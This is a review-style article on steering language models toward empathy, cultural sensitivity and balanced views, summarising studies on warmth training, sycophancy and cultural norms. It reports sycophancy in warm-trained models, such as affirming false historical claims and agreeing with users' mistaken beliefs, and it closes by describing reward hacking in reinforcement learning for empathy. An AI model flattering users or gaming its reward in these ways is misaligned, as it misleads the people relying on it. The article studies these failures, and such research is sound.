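# Steering language models toward empathy, cultural sensitivity and balanced perspectives: methods and their limits

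## What the three traits mean and how models are steered toward them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers turn one into a chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, through further training and standing instructions. This shapes its manner as well as its abilities, including how it answers someone who is grieving, advises a user whose customs differ from those behind most of its training text, or handles a request to argue about abortion. Steering means any deliberate change to a model's training, instructions or internal activity that makes a chosen trait more likely in its replies. Many developers now steer toward empathy, cultural sensitivity and even-handedness on contested questions. These everyday terms have loose meanings, and some of the disagreement in the research comes from people measuring different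 things under the same name.

### Empathy, and what a text model can show of it

*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* notes that psychologists have no single definition of empathy and adopts a strict one. Under that definition, a person empathises only if they are in an emotional state, the state resembles another person's, observing or imagining the other's feeling caused it, and they know where it came from. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, use a broader definition with three parts. Cognitive empathy is recognising and understanding what someone feels. Emotional empathy is sharing the feeling while staying clear about whose it is. Motivational empathy is concern for the person's welfare and a readiness to act on it. A person can have one of these without another, as when a doctor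 correctly recognises a patient's fear but does not share it.

Rubin and colleagues argue that AI systems can manage recognition but lack the other two. Their argument about concern is based on scarcity. A person who listens gives limited time and effort, which shows the friend or patient that they matter, whereas a chatbot gives up nothing to reply and would respond with the same enthusiasm to anyone. This argument is about what empathy means to the person receiving it, and Rubin and colleagues call most of their proposal theoretical.

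Research on steering does not need to settle that argument, because a transcript contains only words. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) examines expressed empathy in messages between people on online support platforms. It grades emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations as absent, weak or strong. Suppose someone writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack. "Everything will be fine" is a weak emotional reaction, and "I feel really sad for you" is a strong one. "This must be terrifying" is a strong interpretation because it names the inferred feeling. Asking whether the person feels alone right now is a strong exploration. A reply that only gives advice is graded absent on all three, even if the advice is good.

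Sharma and colleagues note that the empathy a response expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared experts, crowd workers and language models as raters of 200 text conversations. The models agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd workers did. But the people seeking support had also rated nine of the sub-components themselves, and on six of these the crowd workers came closer to their ratings than the experts did. A model that scores well with trained raters has therefore met a professional standard, but it may not have made a particular person feel understood.

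The same term can also mean different things in different papers. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) uses "affective empathy" to mean producing a response that suits the other person's state, while Rubin and colleagues use it to mean sharing that state. A text model can have affective empathy in the newer sense but not in the older one.

### Warmth and sycophancy

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) define warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer positive intent, through signs of friendliness, trustworthiness and sociability. Expressions of empathy, an informal register, validating language and words like "we" all contribute to it. Because this definition depends on users' impressions, a reply can be warm without showing any understanding of what the user said.

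Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of what is true or useful. Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate how it relates to warmth with a user who writes that they have been feeling down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. One possible reply sympathises and agrees that the Earth is flat, while another corrects the user without offering sympathy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of sycophancy in longer conversations, discusses a similar user whose peers humiliated them for the same belief. Its preferred reply says firmly that the Earth is round and responds warmly to the painful experience.

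The agreeing reply is warm but sycophantic. The curt correction is accurate but doesn't address half of what the user disclosed, a failure that Pulipaka and colleagues call the paternalism trap. The warm correction has neither fault, so a single reply can be both warm and accurate. Whether training a model for one damages the other is a separate empirical question.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a test for sycophancy in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a view of themselves), the reply shifts toward that cue, and the shift makes the reply less grounded in evidence or less likely to correct the user. The flat-Earth message contains a cue whichever reply the model gives, but only the agreeing reply meets the other two conditions. The test also covers replies that contain no false statement, such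 as groundless praise for a user's plan. So far, Li, Barry and colleagues have tried it on only 48 items.

Other researchers draw the line between empathy and sycophancy differently. *ELEPHANT* (2025) defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the value people derive from their self-image, and lists expressions of empathy among the ways a reply can do this. Pulipaka and colleagues object that warranted kindness can then count as a failure. They score sycophancy and the quality of acknowledgement on separate scales. On the acknowledgement scale, a stock sympathetic phrase fails if later replies don't take into account what the user disclosed, and so does calling a frustrated user "traumatized". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which reports four studies of how people perceive sycophancy, raises the possibility that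 some of the qualities that make an assistant seem understanding also make it seem sycophantic.

The choice of scale affects results. If a developer steers a model toward empathy and a test then shows more sycophancy, the model may be endorsing more false beliefs, or the test may be counting sympathy as sycophancy.

### Cultural sensitivity: knowledge, values and conduct

Cultural sensitivity means fitting a reply to the norms, knowledge and values relevant to a user's setting without stereotyping the user. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sorts existing research by whether it deals with language, knowledge of customs, social norms and behaviour, or values. When judging a reply, it helps to separate three abilities: knowing what people in a place usually do, recognising what they care about, and acting suitably on both.

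*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case set in Thailand in which a colleague has presented a project plan containing several errors, and the user wants to know how to give feedback. The documented norm is that people generally avoid criticising others directly. The value behind it is avoiding harm or offence, and the fitting conduct is to point out the errors indirectly. An assistant could explain the norm correctly but fail to apply it, by drafting a message that lists the errors one by one in plain terms. An assistant that advised saying nothing, to avoid giving offence, would also fail, because the norm governs how the criticism is made and the plan still needs fixing.

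Arif and colleagues measured this gap by testing three openly available models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Given only the country and two courses of action, the models picked the documented one in 76% to 87% of cases. When they wrote advice freely, automated judges found the documented behaviour in only 58% to 75%. The gap was wider when the models were given the relevant value but not the country, with 82% to 94% in the choice task and 61% to 75% in free writing. Multiple-choice tests of culture, which are common, will tend to overstate a model's cultural sensitivity.

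Knowledge can also be present and go unused. When the prompt named the country and then stated a false norm for it, the share of suitable free-written answers fell to between 16% and 43%. The researchers then blocked the false statement's influence inside two of the models while they answered. On a sample of 400 scenarios, suitable answers rose from 18% to 58% in one model and from 14% to 67% in the other, about the level each reached when nobody had stated a norm at all. The models had the right information and the user's claim displaced it. (One caution about the scenarios: a language model wrote them from the country profiles of the Cultural Atlas, a reference site, so "suitable" means consistent with one documented norm. Arif and colleagues themselves treat these norms as preferences that vary within a country.)

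People's values do not always match their conduct either. Yao and colleagues gave standard value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, and also asked how they would rank values in concrete situations. The questionnaire profiles only weakly predicted the rankings. This finding is relevant to cultural alignment, which measures how close a model's stated values are to those of a surveyed population. Cultural alignment is narrower than cultural sensitivity, and a high score does not show how the model would word the message to the Thai colleague.

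Stereotyping is the opposite risk. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that a model may reproduce a country's dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement within it. A user in Bangkok who says that her team prefers blunt comments should get help writing them.

### Even-handedness, neutrality and false balance

Even-handedness means giving opposing viewpoints comparable help, depth and quality of argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses much the same definition in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Its example of a failure is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other.

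Even-handedness is different from neutrality. If one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a policy and another asks for one against it, neither essay should be neutral, but the pair can still be even-handed. Anthropic scores refusals separately because a model that declines both requests treats the sides identically but helps neither user. It also scores the mention of counterarguments separately, because a single reply can include plenty of them even when the model's replies as a whole favour one side.

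How much balance a reply needs depends on the question. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. People who agree on every traffic count can still disagree about this because they weigh clean air, deliveries and access for disabled residents differently, so a good reply sets out several positions. But the question of whether the Earth is flat has a settled answer, and giving each side equal space would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one.

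In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) try to make this boundary precise. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. This last criterion is weak because a false belief with enough adherents could pass as reasonable unless a rule excludes it. The authors allow for such rules and acknowledge the danger of false balance. One remedy they suggest is to show how much support each answer has, though they add that the models of the time struggled to do this.

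Many political questions involve both facts and values. For example, the choice to make streets car-free depends on evidence about whether this reduces injuries and on a value judgment about how much inconvenience to shopkeepers a given reduction justifies. An even-handed assistant gives users on either side the same facts but may give them different arguments.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Representing many people's views can mean several things, and Sorensen and colleagues separate three of them.

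- **Overton pluralism** is presenting the range of reasonable answers. The name borrows from the "Overton window" of political science, the set of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. On car-free streets, the reply would cover expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access.
- **Steerable pluralism** is faithfully adopting a perspective on request. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model reasons from that priority throughout.
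- **Distributional pluralism** is giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it. If half of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many runs should split the same way.

Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional condition as P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g). For question x and reference group g, the model's probability of answer y should be close to the share of humans in that group who give it. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate why the group matters with a hypothetical case of two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still matches the overall average of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points (pp) for each group.

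These goals suit different uses. A researcher piloting a survey may want distributional pluralism, but a person seeking advice probably does not, since the model would in effect pick one opinion at random and would give harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Overton pluralism is closest to a balanced overview of a contested topic. Steerable pluralism covers requests to argue one side well, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places cultural alignment in this category too. Steerable pluralism carries the risk of stereotyping. Sorensen and colleagues warn that if the requested perspective is as broad as a nationality, the model may oversimplify the people it is meant to represent.

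### How each steering method acts on a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training and stay fixed while the model processes text. The model uses the weights to compute temporary numbers from the input text, called activations, and uses these to calculate the probability of each possible next fragment of text. A developer can steer the model by changing the input text, the weights, or the activations.

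A **system prompt** is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, which the model processes along with everything the user writes. A developer can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model's weights. Anthropic includes instructions on political even-handedness in the system prompt of its Claude.ai app, and reports that this can make a substantial difference but is not foolproof. The instructions are only part of the text the model processes, and a long or insistent conversation adds much more.

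**Supervised fine-tuning** adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce example replies that the developer has collected. To make models warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and chatbots, had each chatbot reply rewritten in a warmer style that was meant to preserve its content, and trained on the results. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, including features nobody meant to teach, such as length or a tendency not to contradict people.

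**Preference training** changes a model's weights using comparisons between replies. Raters see two or more replies to the same message and choose the better one, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model first learns to predict the raters' choices, and the chat model is then trained to write replies that the second model scores highly. No one has to write an ideal reply, but the raters' choices do not show why they made them. Yao and colleagues stress that a rater may pick a reply for its fluency or its facts as easily as for its values. Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual procedure fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise.

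**Character training** also changes the weights, using a written list of traits as the standard. Anthropic describes using reinforcement learning to reward replies that better match these traits, and calls the process experimental. One trait on its list is discussing politics objectively and avoiding strong partisan stances on complex issues where reasonable people can disagree. The list makes the target public and open to argument, but someone still has to decide which issues qualify.

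**Activation steering** adds a direction associated with a trait to the model's activations as it generates text, without changing the prompt or the weights. Researchers often find this direction by comparing the model's activations on texts that show the trait with those on texts that don't. Adding more of the direction should strengthen the trait, and subtracting the direction should weaken it. The blocking experiment by Arif and colleagues also intervened on activations, but it removed a signal instead of adding one.

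### Five changes that can undo a steered trait

A trait is stable if it persists when circumstances change. The replies can vary, but they should still fit the user's situation. For example, a culturally sensitive assistant should answer a user in Thailand and a user in the Netherlands differently.

*Wording* is the smallest change. A user can rephrase a request, and a developer can rephrase an instruction. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tried a system prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages and told the model not to add unnecessary warmth elsewhere. The model became too reserved on counselling questions as well, which the researchers attributed to it reading the phrase about unnecessary warmth too strictly.

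*Language* matters because developers test models mostly in a few of the many languages users write in. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday behaviours, and compared the estimates with survey ratings. The models severely underestimated the differences between societies. Prompting the models in the local survey language helped only modestly.

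A change of *user* covers who is asking, what they believe and what state they are in. Some tests state the user's culture outright. *CCBENCH* (2026) instead plants behavioural cues in the earlier conversation and checks whether the model adapts to them, which is closer to how people reveal where they come from. Mood also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warmth-trained models lost the most accuracy when the user expressed sadness.

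A trait's effect on performance can vary by task even when the trait itself is stable, so testing only one task can be misleading. Shi and colleagues gave a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, a system prompt asking for warmth in all cases. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.39 to 0.65, perhaps because the detailed prompt also encouraged step-by-step reasoning, but its score on medical reasoning fell from 0.43 to 0.22.

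Short tests cannot detect changes that depend on *conversation length*. Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness examines one response to one short prompt. Over a longer exchange, a model may gradually move away from its assigned or default manner (persona drift), or it may give up a position under repeated pressure. Pulipaka and colleagues test for the second problem with a simulated user who sends five messages, reacts to each reply, and can repeat a request, appeal to personal experience or push back.

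## Fine-tuning experiments on warmth and empathy

Researchers can use fine-tuning to test fairly cleanly whether warmth reduces accuracy. They train one copy of a model on warm replies, leave another unchanged, and ask both the same questions. Ibrahim and colleagues published such an experiment in *Nature* in April 2026 and concluded that training for warmth can make models err more often. In October 2026 Shi and colleagues responded that much of the decline comes from the training conversations themselves, because models trained on such conversations without added warmth also get worse.

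### Training five models to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. They sorted these into six kinds (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice and everything else) and sampled equally from each, so that a model would not learn to be warm only when, for example, writing poems. This gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals by hand.

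They fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the result. (8B means eight billion weights.) They tracked warmth during training with an automatic score called SocioT Warmth. It uses GPT-2, a small, old language model, to calculate whether a text is more probable after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they tested the versions saved at that point. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than the originals'.

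The researchers tested the models on 500 questions each from TriviaQA, which covers general knowledge, TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions. They reworded the MedQA questions so that a user seemed to be asking about a relative. They also used all 125 questions from Disinfo, a set about conspiracy theories and other false stories. The University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, gives an example of how the answers differed. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm copy invited the user to explore the mystery together and claimed that declassified American documents supported the story.

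The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the question set. Warmth training raised the error rate most on the medical questions (8.6 percentage points, pp) and the common misconceptions (8.4 pp), and less on Disinfo (5.4 pp) and TriviaQA (4.9 pp). In a regression that adjusted for the model and the question set, the average rise was 7.43 pp.

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence or two to each question about the user's mood, their relationship with the chatbot, or how much depended on the answer. When the user expressed sadness, the gap in error rates between warm and original models widened to 11.9 percentage points (pp). Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.24 pp when the user expressed admiration for the model. In another variation, the user added a false belief to the question, such as that London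 is the capital of France. Every model did worse on these questions, but the warm models' error rate was 11 pp higher than the originals'.

### How these averages relate to "10 to 30 points"

The 11 pp figure is the whole gap between warm and original models when the user states a false belief, and is not in addition to the 7.43 pp. Across all the moods and situations, the gap was 7.6 pp when the user stated no belief, so a false belief widened it by about 3.4 pp.

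The abstract gives yet another figure, with error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher in the warm models. Even the low end of that range is above the average increase for plain questions. The preprint of the *Nature* paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), lists results for each model, which show where increases of that size occur. The table gives the rise in errors after warmth training, in percentage points, averaged over the four question sets.

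| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Sad and a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |

Only Mistral-Small exceeds 10 percentage points (pp) on plain questions. The top of the range comes from Qwen-32B answering users who are both sad and mistaken. GPT-4o, the only commercial product among the five models, stays below 10 pp throughout. The headline range therefore fairly describes the worse cases but not the typical one.

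The effect of sadness is also less general than its average suggests. It was large in the two Llama models and Qwen-32B, but in GPT-4o and Mistral-Small the gap was smaller with a sad user than with a plain question. With only five models, it is hard to say which pattern is typical.

Announcements of the study simplified the numbers further. The University of Oxford's release repeated the range without saying which conditions produced it. On their institute's website, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". In the worst condition, Qwen-32B's accuracy fell from 77% to 49%, a drop of 28 percentage points, or 36% in relative terms.

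Ibrahim and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself. They note that their tests could overstate the risk, since messages combining a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice. They also think the tests might understate it, since they trained their models on ordinary conversations and a companionship app would probably train on more intimate ones.

### What the controls rule out

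Fine-tuning can harm a model in ways that have nothing to do with the style it teaches, so the researchers looked for other explanations.

The first check compared the general ability of the warm and original models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores changed by less than 3 percentage points, except that Llama-8B's fell from 64% to 55% on MMLU. Mistral-Small scored 70.5% on MMLU both before and after training, but its error rate on the plain questions rose by 15 percentage points. Llama-8B's error rate on those questions barely changed, despite its lower MMLU score. Lost knowledge therefore doesn't explain the errors. The format may matter, since MMLU requires a letter and the four question sets required free text, which leaves room for a model to sympathise, hedge or entertain a conspiracy theory.

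A second possibility was that training had weakened the models' safeguards. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, warm and original models refused at similar rates. But they differed in how often they refused ordinary questions. The original Llama-70B declined 633 medical prompts, and the warm copy declined only 50. The researchers excluded refusals when scoring MedQA, so the warm copy was scored on some questions that the original had declined. Each model received 14,000 medical prompts, so these extra answers can explain only a small part of the gap between their scores.

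Length was another candidate. Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters on average against 877, and the grading favoured long ones: GPT-4o acted as the grader and marked an answer correct if any part of it agreed with the right answer. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a rise of 6.99 pp. (The grader itself seems adequate. In a sample of 235 replies it agreed with one human rater on 90% and with another on 86%.)

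"Cold" fine-tuning is the most important control, because it tests whether any change of style would have raised error rates as much. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies again, this time to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

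The cold control has two weaknesses. GPT-4o's cold training was unstable at the setting used for its warm training, so the researchers cut the learning rate multiplier from 0.25 to 0.1, which changes the model less and so gives it less opportunity to get worse. The two open models had the same settings for warm and cold training, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The second weakness affects all three models. Cold replies are brief and to the point, as good quiz answers are, so cold training may have given the models some useful practice for the test. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the two styles may differ in more than warmth, but the University of Oxford's release states without this caveat that "warmth itself is the cause".

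Finally, they asked for warmth through a system prompt. The paper describes the trade-offs as similar but smaller and less consistent. In the preprint's averages, the warm prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4.1 pp on plain questions and by 5.9 to 11.8 pp when the user stated a false belief. But it raised Llama-70B's accuracy by 4.4 pp on plain questions, and its effect when the user stated a false belief ranged from a gain of 1.4 pp to a loss of 3.7 pp. Qwen-32B's results support the idea that warmth and accuracy trade off regardless of how a developer makes a model warmer, but Llama-70B's mostly do not.

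### A baseline with the tone left alone

Shi and colleagues point out that the *Nature* paper did not compare models trained on warm replies with models trained on the same replies in their original tone. If warmth made the models worse, training on the original replies should have left them unharmed. To test this, they rebuilt the procedure with 15,870 ShareGPT conversations and trained three small models on several versions of them. One version kept ChatGPT's replies unchanged, and another rewrote them using the warm instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues' system-prompt test. The table shows five of their eleven tests. Each cell gives the score in per cent for the original model, the copy trained on unchanged replies, and the copy trained on warm replies.

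| Test | Llama-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 39 / 25 / 41 | 83 / 84 / 80 | 82 / 55 / 59 |
| TruthfulQA | 74 / 65 / 65 | 82 / 73 / 76 | 73 / 70 / 71 |
| TriviaQA | 66 / 64 / 60 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 49 / 35 / 44 |
| MedQA | 59 / 57 / 56 | 66 / 63 / 62 | 68 / 58 / 59 |
| MASK (honesty) | 50 / 34 / 42 | 31 / 63 / 65 | 68 / 42 / 57 |

Fine-tuning on conversations with their tone unchanged substantially lowered some scores. Llama-8B lost 9 pp on TruthfulQA, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 27 pp in mathematics. The warm copy scored below the unchanged-tone copy in only five of the fifteen comparisons, and never by more than 4 pp. Comparing only the warm copies with the original models would have made warmth appear responsible for losses caused by training on the conversations themselves.

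Shi and colleagues attribute those losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between a model's training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of rambling conversations over many turns, while the tests mostly pose a single precise question. The size of DeepSeek-R1's loss in mathematics would fit this explanation, since its developers trained it to reason at length before answering, and ChatGPT's replies in ShareGPT do not show such reasoning. The mismatch does not always lower scores, as Qwen3-8B's honesty score doubled.

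The cold models are the main evidence against a pure data effect. They learned from the same conversations as the warm models, so they should also have deteriorated if the conversations alone were responsible, but they didn't. One objection is that terse rewriting fixed the mismatch by making the replies more like quiz answers. That may partly explain the results for Llama-70B, which improved after cold training. It explains the Qwen-32B results less well, because the cold copy stayed within about 1 pp of the original in nearly every condition while the warm copy lost up to 28 pp.

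The two experiments also differ in how heavily the models were trained. Ibrahim and colleagues made two passes over 1,617 conversations. Shi and colleagues made one pass over almost ten times as many, so their models processed about five times as much conversation. They also used twice the learning rate used for the open models in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues' models had about 8 billion weights, and small models may be easier to damage (Llama-8B was the only model in the *Nature* paper whose MMLU score fell). Heavy training on small models could therefore cause losses that lighter training on a 70-billion-weight model would not.

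There is a further gap between the studies, and I think it matters more than model size. 

The largest effects in the *Nature* paper appeared in free-text answers to users who were sad, mistaken or both. Shi and colleagues tested their ShareGPT-trained models on multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, without adding moods or false beliefs to the questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little harm in multiple-choice tests. The reply therefore bears mainly on the 7.43-percentage-point effect for plain questions and leaves the results for sad and mistaken users largely untested.

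Warm rewriting probably caused some of the errors in the larger models, at least in Qwen-32B, but how much of the average rise in errors it caused is unknown. An experiment could settle the matter by training the larger models on the same 1,617 conversations with the replies unchanged, then testing them with questions from sad or mistaken users.

### Matching the tone to the task

If mismatched training data causes the harm, better-matched data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of datasets like those in their tests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote every reply warmly. In the other, which they call adaptive, the tone depended on the source of the question: direct for mathematics, logic and law; firm for users who made mistaken claims; professional for medicine and safety; and warm for emotional support.

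The warm version did far less harm than ShareGPT training. Llama-8B lost 1 percentage point in mathematics and none on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. This is good evidence that a model can learn from uniformly warm replies and still get its facts right.

But the models trained on the matched data also gained less empathy. On CounselBench, where GPT-4o rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, warm ShareGPT training had raised Llama-8B's score by 0.81 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.94. Warm training on the matched data raised their scores by only 0.14 and 0.09, and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.39. The models may have kept some of their accuracy because they had not become much warmer. This is only a suspicion, because CounselBench is a narrow measure with just 100 distinct questions.

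The warm models also became less honest on MASK. This test pressures a model to assert something false, for instance by requesting an article that "proves" the moon landing was a hoax, and checks whether the reply contradicts what the model otherwise states to be true. Scores fell from 50% to 27% in Llama-8B, from 31% to 22% in Qwen3-8B and from 68% to 55% in DeepSeek-R1. The adaptive models scored higher than the warm ones, at 42%, 51% and 62%. Both versions used the same user prompts, so the difference probably comes from the style of the replies.

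That result fits poorly with the title *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, and it also needs some caution. MASK has 125 items here, so chance could shift a score by several points. The matched data also had no unchanged-tone version, the control that Shi and colleagues had found missing elsewhere. The comparison therefore shows that uniform warmth did worse than varied tone, but not how a model trained on plain replies to the same prompts would have done.

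Adaptive training improved resistance to sycophancy, but from a very low starting point. In the test, the model reads about a user with a stated opinion on philosophy, language research or politics, then chooses an answer. Llama-8B disagreed with the user in 3.7% of cases before adaptive training and 9.6% after. Qwen3-8B rose from 6.4% to 7.9%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 4.3% to 5.6%. On two-option questions, a model that ignored the user's opinion would be expected to disagree with it about half the time. All three models still sided with the user more than 90% of the time, even after training on replies that firmly corrected people.

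A system prompt did better on this measure. Shi and colleagues tried eight prompts on Llama-8B and GPT-4o-mini, and the best one put accuracy before tone. With it, Llama-8B departed from the user's view in 22.8% of cases, more than twice the rate with adaptive training, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 11%. Warm prompts had mixed effects, as in the earlier study. The all-purpose warm prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's TriviaQA score from 73% to 62%, but scoring required an exact match, so a correct but chattier answer could count as wrong. The same prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's MASK score from 12% to 44% and lowered Llama-8B's from 50% to 38%.

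Adaptive training, which varied the tone of replies, lowered Llama-8B's score on a coding test from 43% to 32%. It was also coarse, because the tone of each reply depended on which dataset the question came from. A frightened parent's question about a child's symptoms would get the professional tone used for medicine, though it also calls for some warmth.

### Factual questions in emotional wording

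Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test models on messages like that parent's, using 1,664 questions from ten of their datasets. They wrote short statements of sadness, anger, happiness and desperation and placed one before or after each question, which gave eight versions of every item. The question stayed the same, so any change in the score comes from the added words. They tested Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1, each in its original form and after warm or adaptive training on the matched data.

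Emotional wording lowered accuracy on open-ended medical reasoning in five of the six models. The original Llama-8B fell the most, from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. It scored 42% when the emotional sentence came first and 17% when it came last. After warm training, emotional wording lowered Llama-8B's accuracy only from 53% to 49%.

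MASK honesty scores, by contrast, rose by 5 to 24 pp in all six models. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional wording makes a model more careful. Another possibility is distraction, since a model that comforts a desperate user may write less of the hoax article it was asked for. In the adaptive Llama-8B, emotional wording placed after the request raised honesty by 37 pp and lowered mathematics scores by 7 pp, and both changes were smaller when the emotional wording came first. That pattern would fit the distraction explanation.

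EMOFACT does not reproduce Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warmth reduces accuracy more when users express emotion. On its emotional versions of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, the warm copies scored within 4 pp of the originals, whereas the earlier study found a gap of 13 pp for Llama-8B with sad users. The difference may be due to EMOFACT's matched training data, its milder warmth, or the multiple-choice format of two of these tests. EMOFACT also never pairs an emotion with a false belief about the factual question, the combination that produced the worst result in the *Nature* paper.

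Some of its items are so artificial that what counts as an error is debatable. In one, the user asks for the average of three typing speeds, requests only a number, and ends by saying they are drowning in despair. A response to the despair counts as a failure in the mathematics score, though many people would want the model to give one.

### Whether the warmth scores measure empathy

Both sides of the dispute depend on automatic measures of warmth or empathy, and Shi and colleagues found serious problems with one of them. SocioT Warmth, the score that tracked training in the *Nature* experiment, scored "Just OK." higher than "That sounds really tough" and a longer sympathetic reply lowest of all. Its rankings of paired replies agreed with those of human raters in 31% of cases, compared with 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 78% for GPT-4o when those models acted as judges.

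This weakens the *Nature* paper less than it might seem, because Ibrahim and colleagues set out to measure warmth, not empathy, and had people confirm that the trained models' replies were warmer. But the finding does make the automatic score a doubtful guide for developers who want empathy.

As an alternative, Shi and colleagues trained four evaluators on about 45,000 texts with human empathy ratings. The best agreed with people in 78% of pairs, about the same as the general-purpose judges. Much of that agreement came from easy pairs, in which one reply was sympathetic and the other terse. When two replies had similar length and content and differed only in how they treated the user's feelings, no evaluator agreed with people in more than 61% of cases. The scoring counted near-ties as disagreements, which lowers all these figures. Studies of how people rate empathic replies face a related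 difficulty, because different users judge the same text by different standards.

According to these evaluators and the two judges, warm training on the matched data produced the most empathetic replies in 17 of 18 comparisons among the original, warm and adaptive models. Adaptive training sometimes lowered empathy scores. A developer who chose adaptive over warm training would therefore trade some expressed empathy for better results on honesty and sycophancy.

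### Rewarding empathy directly

Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each reply the model writes, not example replies. The model will learn whatever earns a high score, including behavior its designers did not intend.

*RLVER* (2025) takes its reward from a simulated user. A program plays a person in conversation with the model and updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so a conversation that ends with a score of 80 earns 0.8.

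The score more commonly comes from a second model trained on raters' choices. That model can be opaque, and the chat model may learn to produce odd replies that the second model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. *RLVER* uses a deterministic emotion score to avoid this, and calls the reward verifiable for that reason. However, the score verifies only the state of the simulation, not whether a real person would feel better or whether the comforting reply was true. If the simulated user cheered up on hearing that a false belief was correct, the formula would reward the model for saying so.

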